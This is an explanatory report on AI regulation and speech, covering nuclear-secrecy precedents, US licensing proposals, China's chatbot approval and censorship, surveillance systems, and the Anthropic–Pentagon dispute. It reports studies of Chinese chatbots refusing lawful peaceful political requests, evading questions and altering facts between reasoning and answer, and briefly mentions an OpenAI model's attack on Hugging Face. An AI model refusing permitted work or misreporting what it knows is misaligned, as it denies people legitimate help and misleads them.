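Making fissile material takes enrichment plants or reactors, which are expensive and difficult to hide. Treaties and American promises to defend allies also discouraged countries from trying to build nuclear weapons. Secrecy probably delayed some programmes, as the German error over graphite suggests, but nobody can separate its effect from that of these other factors.

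Secrecy also had drawbacks. In March 1950 officials seized and burned 3,000 copies of Scientific American over an article about atomic energy by Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the wartime bomb project. The incident attracted little press coverage or protest, according to Today in Civil Liberties History. In 1979 Bethe gave evidence for the government against The Progressive. Warren thought citizens could debate nuclear policy without technical details. Erwin Knoll, The Progressive's editor, replied that the secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security and that only open debate would make the country safe. The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of America's Nobel laureates, worried about both non-proliferation and press freedom and urged the two sides to settle out of court. It warned that other technologies, such as genetic engineering, might one day produce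 knowledge that was too dangerous to publish but raised questions the public needed to discuss.

Horowitz finds it startling how little fundamental physics has advanced since the era of Einstein and von Neumann, and wonders whether the government classified ideas that would have helped. He offers no example and says he does not know what officials classified. The law covers weapons and fissile material, and physicists developed the modern theory of elementary particles openly in the 1960s and 1970s.

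### Andreessen's account of the White House meetings

Marc Andreessen, Horowitz's partner in a venture capital firm, made nuclear secrecy part of the argument about AI. In December 2024, in an interview with Bari Weiss for The Free Press, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, he described meetings that the two men had held with Biden administration officials that May. By his account, officials told them that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. They also advised the two men against funding AI start-ups. He said the officials described AI as a business for "two or three big companies", which the government would control and protect from competition, in a passage later quoted by the conservative advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2026). TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was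 'very scared' after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reported that the meetings played a key part in his decision to endorse Donald Trump.

Horowitz's version of the exchange is less sweeping. He recalled telling a White House official that AI is mathematics, so restricting models would mean outlawing some mathematics. The official replied that the government could do that, had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s, and still kept some of that work classified. In his account, the official claimed the power but did not announce a plan to use it.

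Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Weiss that he did not think Andreessen's account was true. Fox Business's *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* quotes him as saying that he had attended meetings with the administration and other AI companies, and that nobody had proposed limiting AI to a few firms that would have to obey the government. Both men had a stake in the matter, since Andreessen's firm would have lost investments under such a policy and Altman's company would probably have been among the few it protected.

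The clip circulated again in March 2026, when David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, endorsed it and added that Biden's AI staff had gone on to work for Anthropic. Their later jobs are not evidence of what they said in 2024. *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, an article on the technology site Techdirt, makes the opposite political point, that the president the two investors supported is now restricting AI himself.

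The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 exempted published model weights, which fits poorly with a plan to make the field secret. No existing law would have allowed such a plan either. The Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear weapons and fissile material, and Mark and Scher found that no agency has authority to classify AI research. Even if officials did say they could classify the mathematics of AI, they would have needed a new statute from Congress to do it.

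### Whether the Constitution would allow it

Mark and Scher's paper examines what such a statute could lawfully contain. Alex Mark, who did most of the work, was a fellow at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They favour both licensing models and classifying some research, but conclude that licensing is much easier to defend under the Constitution.

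A ban on publishing AI research would have to meet the Pentagon Papers test of direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 officials could point to the known effects of hydrogen bombs. Mark and Scher conceded in September 2025 that AI had not been shown to be comparably destructive. Later incidents, such as the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face, are evidence that models can cause harm, but a judge would need evidence that publishing a particular research method would cause harm.

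To stop someone from printing a classified paper, the government has to go to court. Prosecuting them after publication is awkward because a trial may reveal more of the secret. In 2008 prosecutors accused Ben-Ami Kadish, an American, of passing about 150 documents to Israel. They charged him with espionage, even though some of the documents held nuclear secrets and the Atomic Energy Act also applied. An AI secrecy law would probably run into the same problem and leave officials relying on bans before publication, which courts distrust most.

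Licensing the release of models could survive a First Amendment challenge if the law included the four safeguards that courts require of such schemes. How hard a court would look at the law depends on what it regulates:

- If the rule is neutral about content, the government needs only an important interest and a rule substantially related to it. Mark and Scher put tests for scheming or power-seeking here, because they are meant to examine a model's conduct.
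- If the rule singles out subjects, such as instructions for making biological weapons, the government needs a compelling interest and a rule that restricts little more speech than necessary.

They expect a licensing law to contain both kinds of rule, and think it could pass both tests. Courts have upheld several restrictions on software since the Bernstein case, including the prosecution of an engineer who exported software for simulating nuclear reactions. Mark and Scher contrast such restrictions with real censorship, citing the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. The difference is clear today, but it would fade if the licensing office used its power to extract concessions on speech, as the James Madison Institute fears.

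Administrative law is a bigger obstacle. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher are sure AI licensing is one. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents secure supplies for national defence. Mark and Scher think this law is a poor basis for stopping a company from releasing something.

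Even with a new statute, an agency would be slow to issue rules. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a major draft rule. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90. An agency also needs separate approval to ask ten or more companies the same questions. That process takes about 208 days, followed by a final review of up to 60 more. Developers can release several models in that time, so Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from most of these steps.

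Their point about speed is reasonable, but the exemptions would remove the stage at which outsiders can object to a rule before it takes effect. Developers could still go to court over a refused licence, but users and independent researchers, who would have no licence to defend, would lose their main chance to be heard. For people who think power is arbitrary unless those subject to it have some control over it, that is a serious loss.

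Due process would give companies only limited protection. Courts recognise no fundamental right to innovate, so a restriction that does not affect speech only has to be rational. A company that officials single out for no rational reason could sue, as an Illinois homeowner did when her village demanded a 33-foot strip of her land to connect her to the water supply but only 15 feet from her neighbours. A company would also be entitled to a fair procedure before losing a licence it already held. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether he might be at fault. In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing later, as it can when it seizes diseased food.

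These protections begin only when a company has a legal claim to the licence. Mark and Scher therefore advise Congress to define when that claim starts, and to let licences expire unless developers renew them. Expiring licences would make it easier to withdraw a dangerous model, but would also leave every developer regularly dependent on the agency's goodwill. Mark and Scher leave open whether the government would have to compensate companies whose models it blocked. On its page for the paper, Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the institute describes the analysis as a starting point on a subject outside the supervising team's expertise.

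### Chips and fissile material

Mark and Scher compare advanced chips to fissile material and better algorithms to nuclear science. The comparison holds to some extent because frontier developers need large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Officials can therefore restrict the hardware without reading anyone's research. Nuclear history suggests that controlling materials works better than secrecy and interferes less with speech.

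The 1954 Act dealt with civilian uses of fissile material by licensing a modest number of power companies and laboratories. A licensing system for AI chips would involve far more owners, most of them doing nothing dangerous, because the processors that train AI models also do scientific computing, render films and run the chatbots that millions of people use at work. Chips are also harder to trace than fissile material, which is radioactive and comes from a few distinctive kinds of plant. Current plans to monitor chips are partly an attempt to make up for this.

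Physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb, and engineers can get only so close to it. The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability has no known minimum, and the amount needed falls as researchers find better algorithms and these methods spread. Mark and Scher acknowledge that developers may eventually not need huge data centres. A limit on chips that stops a dangerous model one year may therefore fail to stop an equally capable one a few years later.

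Every nuclear bomb needs its own fissile material, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights at will. The copies still need chips to run, so a chip shortage would limit how widely the thief could use the model.

The government could lose the Progressive case without losing control of the bomb because the material was still scarce. Officials may not have that safety margin with AI. If better algorithms make chip controls less effective, officials could extend the controls to smaller and more common machines, including those in ordinary offices and homes. Or they could try to keep the algorithms secret, but that is the policy Mark and Scher think courts are most likely to strike down, and it would be hard to enforce. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard, posted top-secret documents about the war in Ukraine in online chat rooms, even though the government had vetted everyone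 allowed to read them. Much AI research is done by people who have no security clearance and can share it from a personal computer.

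## China: state approval of chatbots and surveillance with AI

Since 2023, Chinese officials have vetted public chatbots, checking what they say about politics as well as whether they are dangerous. China's vetting therefore provides unusually direct evidence of how government licensing of AI affects speech. The government also uses AI to watch its citizens.

### How a filing duty became a licence

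China's approval system for chatbots began as a filing requirement. From March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms (software that picks the posts or videos each user sees) could influence public opinion had to send basic details to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. In July 2023 the government issued its Interim Measures on generative AI, which cover chatbots and image generators. They repeat the earlier duty in nearly the same terms, requiring providers whose services could shape opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms.

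Officials then built a stricter procedure alongside the old one. A detailed account comes from Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk. The pseudonymous author read the official documents and interviewed Chinese lawyers who had taken companies through the process:

1. The company files its algorithm, which is largely a formality. Many services that the public will not use directly need nothing more.
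2. For a public chatbot, the company also submits a report on its own safety tests, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It opens test accounts so that the regulator's provincial office, or a contractor, can question the model before launch.
4. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company adjusts the model and the officials test it again, sometimes for several rounds.
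5. Once the regulator accepts the filing, the company can launch. Officials stay in contact with it afterwards, much as they do with social media platforms.

The lawyers contradicted one another on some points, such as who runs the tests, and said that the procedure kept changing. Scholars also disagree about whether to call it registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many firms merely register their assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan concluded that officials had turned registration into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan's conclusion for public chatbots.

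No company formally fails the review. A developer whose model falls short adjusts it and tries again, and the regulator publishes only the successful filings. A developer that keeps having to try again has no refusal to challenge. The process therefore lacks prompt decisions and access to a judge, two of the safeguards that American courts require of licensing that affects speech.

The industry has kept growing under the procedure. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* shows 302 registered services at the end of 2024. By November 2025 there were 611, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study by CEIAS, a Slovak institute that researches Asia.

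*Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) treats this history as a warning for the United States, where officials have begun reviewing some models before release. Chinese officials turned a light duty into a veto, largely through the way they applied the rules. But those rules covered services that could influence public opinion from the start, so they are weaker evidence that a review limited to cyberattacks or biological weapons would spread to politics.

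### What the test contains

The Interim Measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, turns these requirements into a test that lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group includes subversion and harm to the national image, along with terrorism and pornography. The others cover discrimination, commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

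Companies write the test questions themselves, within these limits:

| Material | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | At least 90% of sampled answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | It refuses at most 5% |
| Blocked keywords | 10,000 | Weekly updates |

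Some of the questions a model should answer are about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company cannot pass by having its model refuse to discuss China. The model has to talk about these subjects without producing forbidden content.

The standard also requires a company to sample a data source before collecting from it, and to reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The company must suspend service to users who repeatedly enter such material, and must tell users about this rule. Models that run on a phone or computer need a security module that keeps logs.

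The standard is formally a recommendation, but CEIAS reports that providers must submit the test set to get approval. The standard's English translators, at Georgetown University, doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. But officials do enforce the political parts. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes a campaign from April to July 2025 in which the regulator had companies improve their filters for politically sensitive material. One developer, Baichuan, stopped using data sources that officials considered questionable.

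### How Chinese models answer

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They took the subjects from censored social media posts, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and DeepSeek, the newest of them, refused about 36%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

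China's regulator tests chatbots for refusals before launch, which is a more direct explanation for the gap between Chinese and American models than the alternatives, though Pan and Xu acknowledge that their findings don't prove the rules caused the refusals. Chinese models might also differ because they learn from Chinese text, which decades of censorship have thinned out. Pan and Xu found that every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, which fits that explanation, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused far less on 30 milder topics. ChatGLM refused least of the Chinese models and was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect, though its academic origins could also explain its openness.

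A more precise experiment changed only the place in a request. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Each came in three versions, identical except for the names of the cities and the government. The models refused these shares of the requests in English:

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
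|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

When asked to help organise a petition in a Canadian city, the Chinese model Kimi gave a detailed plan, but it refused to do so for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models also refused more often when a request involved organising other people (60%) than when it only expressed an opinion (33%). This held even for activity in support of the government, where they refused 54% of requests that involved organising and 24% of those that only expressed an opinion. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, these refusals deny people help with the kind of organising that would let society check the state.

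The models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests, three of the four could tell such criticism from mobilisation about 95% of the time, so confusion does not explain the refusals. Developers may block too much because officials punish them for blocking too little, but the experiment cannot show whether regulation, training data or general caution produced the pattern. A separate comparison of political requests with other harmful ones found no statistically clear difference between the Chinese and American models.

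Counting refusals misses part of the effect. In Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' political answers avoided the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2% in English. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 646 sensitive topics, nearly all in Chinese. Sometimes the service returned only an error message, "Content Exists Risk". According to CEIAS's summary of this audit, facts that appeared in the model's reasoning were also missing or altered in its final answer. Refusal counts can also overstate the effect, because a model sometimes declines to discuss a politician when it does not know who the person is, as *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) notes.

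The rules also seem to affect answers that have nothing to do with China. In April 2026 CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. On the ten most affected topics, the official Chinese line replaced much or all of the answer 24% of the time in English and 59% in Mandarin. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi soon turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. Alibaba's Qwen gave such answers about 14% of the time in either language, so developers working under the same rules can produce quite different models. These results are consistent with Mark and Scher's worry that a compulsory safety test could change a model's answers on unrelated subjects.

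The CEIAS experiment is limited because it included only one run of each question in each language, used the American model Claude to score the answers, and accessed the models through an intermediary whose suppliers may add their own instructions.

### Whether censorship travels with the weights

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so foreigners can run the models without Beijing's permission. It is unclear how much of the censorship remains when they do. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1's answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China with those of mostly Western models. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed markedly in all ten categories, but those of a copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. CEIAS, however, cites a study that found censorship in DeepSeek-R1's weights when researchers ran the model on their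 own machines. Users who avoid the developer's servers may therefore escape some of the restrictions, but not necessarily all of them.

Chinese censorship can also influence foreign models that no Chinese official has approved. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Liu and colleagues cite research that found Chinese state media in training data and showed that exposure to this material makes a model more favourable to the institutions the media praise. A foreign developer can reduce this effect by choosing its data carefully, but a Chinese developer that did the same would still have to pass the state's approval test.

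### Facial recognition and protest

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, is the best-known study of Chinese surveillance. It examines whether facial recognition helps the authorities suppress unrest, and whether their demand for it helps the companies that make it. According to ScienceBlog, the study used 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, from a database of news events, and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. After unrest, local authorities bought more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras.

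It was harder to find out whether the cameras worked, because police buy them where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison could make cameras look as if they caused protests. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but cannot be changed by police purchases. In places that had already invested heavily in facial recognition, weather that favoured protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. The technology thus weakened the link between weather and protest, but this result is not a direct count of the protests the cameras prevented.

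The suppliers benefited as well. MIT News reported that companies produced about 49% more software in the two years after winning a facial recognition contract than before. They developed more products for both commercial customers and the government. In this case, government spending on repression funded innovation, although economists often expect repression to hold innovation back.

The findings rely on news reports, which China censors, so some of the measured decline in protest could be a decline in reporting. Places that buy many cameras may also spend more on ordinary policing, and the two effects are hard to separate. The data end in 2020, before chatbots and before the protests of November 2022, when people in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities demonstrated against pandemic lockdowns despite heavy surveillance.

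The harshest system is in Xinjiang, where police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to monitor the mostly Muslim Uyghur minority. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes how the platform combines biometric, medical, location and communications data with records of residents' electricity and water use. Officials can report residents for donating to a mosque, and some of the connected cameras run software designed to recognise Uyghur faces. The platform used simple rules rather than machine learning to mark people for detention, so the police needed a great deal of data and the power to detain people, but not an especially capable AI.

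### Social credit

Many Western accounts describe a national "social credit" score that rates every Chinese citizen's behaviour, and Sania and colleagues also describe the system as behavioural scoring. No such single score exists. The name covers several separate arrangements:

- Courts keep a blacklist of people who have not complied with judgments, typically by failing to pay a debt they can afford. People on it cannot buy plane tickets or seats on many high-speed trains.
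- Regulators keep records of companies' compliance with the law, which make up much of the system.
- Some cities have run their own points schemes. In Rongcheng, on the east coast, residents started with 1,000 points and could gain or lose them.
- Sesame Credit, often mistaken for the state's score, is a commercial rating from Ant Group, the company behind the payment service Alipay.

These arrangements still raise questions about freedom, especially when one agency punishes someone for an offence that another recorded, but they rely mainly on shared lists and databases. The belief in an all-seeing score exaggerates the role of AI in China and draws attention away from the far more coercive Xinjiang platform.

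### Beijing's reasons and its missing AI law

Chinese officials justify control as protecting both safety and growth. In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, spoke of guarding against risks while ensuring "both development and security", according to WAM's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). Some of their reasons closely resemble American ones. In October 2026 the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of some of the most powerful models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reported that the ministry cited attacks on critical infrastructure and the need to keep AI under human control. The draft exempts open-source technology and research that is already public.

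These are serious reasons, and Chinese citizens need protection from cyberattacks as much as anyone. But they do not justify a chatbot's refusal to help organise a peaceful petition. The other official reason, social stability, could, because it implies that organised citizens are a danger in themselves.

These controls rest on ministry rules, technical standards and older laws on data and cybersecurity, because China still has no general AI law. In May 2026 the government promised to speed one up, but National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) shows that none of the 14 drafts due to go to the legislature concerned AI. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on 3 November an official of the state planning agency again promised to speed up a comprehensive law, along with safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. A statute could give developers deadlines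 and a right of appeal, but the plans Caixin describes concern safety, ethics, data and computing power.

### The same tools in democracies

Sania and colleagues compared the Xinjiang platform with five systems elsewhere: Flock Safety's number-plate cameras in the United States, police facial recognition vans in Britain, a welfare fraud detector in Amsterdam, an Israeli military system for choosing targets in Gaza, and face-based payment on the Moscow metro. They traced each system from conception to current use through public documents, audits, leaks and press investigations. They had expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ between democracies and autocracies, but found the same kinds in both. Officials merged databases, reused civilian records for policing, left gaps in the law and ignored written safeguards.

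The Moscow system began as a convenience for passengers, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people over protests. In the United States, Flock cameras operate in more than 6,000 cities. Police must record a reason for each search, but many enter one too vague for an auditor to check. Private owners can also share footage informally with federal agencies, which lets the agencies get around state laws. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that liberal constitutions tend to move intrusive monitoring into private hands without ending it, and Flock is a good example.

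The study cannot show that democracy makes no difference. It looked for features that enable abuse and left features that prevent it for later work. It covered six systems with enough information available in English, which favours cases that journalists or auditors had already exposed. A vague search log in Ohio and a detention list in Xinjiang may share a design flaw without doing comparable harm.

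Their own evidence suggests that the difference lies in openness. In Amsterdam, developers found that the welfare system wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than others. The city dismantled it after a series of bias audits, and it is the only one of the six that officials are known to have shut down for such a reason. British police let outside researchers evaluate their vans, and the researchers criticised how much discretion officers had in using them, but the police have continued to expand the programme. Openness gave critics in both countries evidence to use, although only Amsterdam's officials acted on it. The Xinjiang authorities have not published even the results of their pilot.

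## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and weapons

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon then declared the company a risk to national security, and two federal courts have since disagreed about whether it could do so.

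### From supplier to security risk

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to 200 million dollars. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

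In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Amodei thought Claude was too unreliable to kill without supervision, an objection that would weaken as models improved. He objected to mass surveillance because existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, and better models would strengthen that objection. He repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

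A military operation added to the tension. Anthropic gave the court press reports identifying the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's part in the operation while talking to another contractor. Lin found no evidence showing what the executive was worried about or that Anthropic tried to stop the use. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

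On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. Lin later remarked that these threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

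Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave heavy users such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He also barred any company that does business with the military from having any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped an aircraft maker with military contracts from using Claude even for payroll.

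Michael finished a four-page risk assessment on 2 March, the next working day, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March under two laws. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael e-mailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. On 5 March the Pentagon told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued on 9 March. It challenged the use of the older law in California and the use of the newer one in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress sends challenges under the newer law straight to that court.

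### What "lawful" surveillance covers

Hegseth replied that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, according to an opinion article in The Washington Times (2026). If so, Anthropic's clause added no new restriction, and the Pentagon had nothing to lose by accepting it. His argument holds for wiretaps and house searches, which generally require a warrant under the Fourth Amendment, but it is much weaker for information that people have already given to companies.

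In two cases in the 1970s, the Supreme Court ruled that the Fourth Amendment does not protect records people hand to a bank or the numbers they dial through a phone company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it made an exception, requiring investigators to get a warrant before obtaining a week or more of a phone's location history from the phone company. The justices called the decision narrow, and it concerned records the government had compelled a company to produce.

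Data brokers sell similar records, collected from phone apps and advertising systems, to anyone who pays. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator's office that it bought phone location data and did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for this. Under the Pentagon's intelligence manual, information counts as publicly available if the public can buy it. A federal privacy law bars phone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process, but it does not cover most brokers. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to close this gap, but the Senate never voted on the bill.

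Agencies do set some limits on themselves. The Defense Intelligence Agency said that its staff needed special permission to look up phones inside the United States and had received it five times in two and a half years. Officials can also argue that it would be odd to bar American intelligence officers from reading data that an advertising firm or a foreign spy service can buy. Critics answer that the government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people, and that an agency can change its internal rules without asking Congress.

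Until recently, the labor that surveillance required protected people more than these rules did. Suppose an analyst needs a day to gather one person's scattered records into a file. Compiling files on all 340 million Americans would then occupy about 1.4 million analysts for a year, so agencies would look only at people they already suspected. If a model can compile each file for a dollar's worth of computing, the whole set costs 340 million dollars, which a large agency can afford. The Xinjiang police platform already combined records using simple rules, but a language model can also read text that simple software handles badly, such as letters of complaint, forum posts and parish newsletters.

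Anthropic wrote in its statement of 26 February that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can turn them into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale". Buying the records, storing them, matching the names and summarising the result may each be lawful, so an "any lawful use" clause could allow the government to compile a file on everyone. This does not show that the Pentagon was building such files. The files would also contain errors, because a model can confuse two people with the same name and no analyst would be checking.

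The law restricts autonomous weapons even less, and no American statute forbids them. A Pentagon directive requires that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force and that senior officials review new autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon can rewrite it. A contract for all lawful uses would allow a fully autonomous weapon that passed the review.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

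OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI said the contract let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. The contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using the models to direct autonomous weapons, but tied these limits largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. The models would run only on cloud servers, behind safety filters that OpenAI controlled, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would stay involved.

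Amodei attacked the deal in an internal memo, which the news site The Information published on 4 March. He called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and wrote that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said about it was lies. He also wrote that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic because it had not supported Trump and because it favoured AI regulation. Amodei ran a rival that had just lost the Pentagon's business, so his claims are weak evidence on their own.

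The criticism of the original wording was fair, because a promise to respect existing law does not protect people from surveillance that the law allows, such as the purchase of bulk data. In early March, after public criticism, OpenAI said the Pentagon had agreed to add a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. That brought the terms close to what Anthropic had asked for on surveillance, although the word "deliberately" leaves room for analysts to collect data on Americans while pursuing someone else.

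OpenAI also kept more practical control than Anthropic had. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude Gov, the version for national security users, and had no technical way to enforce its two limits, so it relied on the Pentagon to honor them. A company that runs the model on servers it controls has a better chance of noticing a breach and stopping it. But both arrangements are private contracts, so the parties can change them without a vote and often without telling the public.

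### Two courts and two laws

On 26 March Lin blocked the government's measures while the case before her continued. The D.C. Circuit declined to do the same on 8 April. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the appeals court's reasoning that a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" mattered less than keeping judges from managing how the military gets AI during a war. The two courts' final rulings differed in the same way.

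| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252, enacted in the 2011 defence act | 41 U.S.C. 4713, a 2018 act on supply-chain security |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" that may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Why officials acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
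| When Anthropic could respond | Should have been before the designation | Afterwards was soon enough |
| Result | Designation void | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

Lin read the statute in her case as a defence against hidden attacks such as malicious code, and found that it did not fit a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The Pentagon had also changed its account of the danger. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off around a military operation, but a week later he no longer made this claim. A model installed on military systems is a fixed file that Anthropic cannot reach, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The remaining concern was that Anthropic would secretly sabotage a future version. Lin wrote that many software suppliers could do that, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions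 and criticised the Pentagon in public.

The Pentagon had skipped steps too. The 2011 law requires the secretary to explain to Congress which milder measures he considered, and Hegseth discussed none in his letters. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

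To win its free-speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the measures, and the government then had to show that it would have taken the same measures without those statements. Hegseth had condemned the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael had listed its hostility in the press among the factors that raised the risk in his memo. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without causing any security concern. Lin ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation, but she rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier.

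Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, began by interpreting the word "manipulate" in the 2018 act to mean arranging, operating or controlling something skilfully, according to the trade association CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so under this definition it manipulates Claude every time it trains a version. Katsas had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported.

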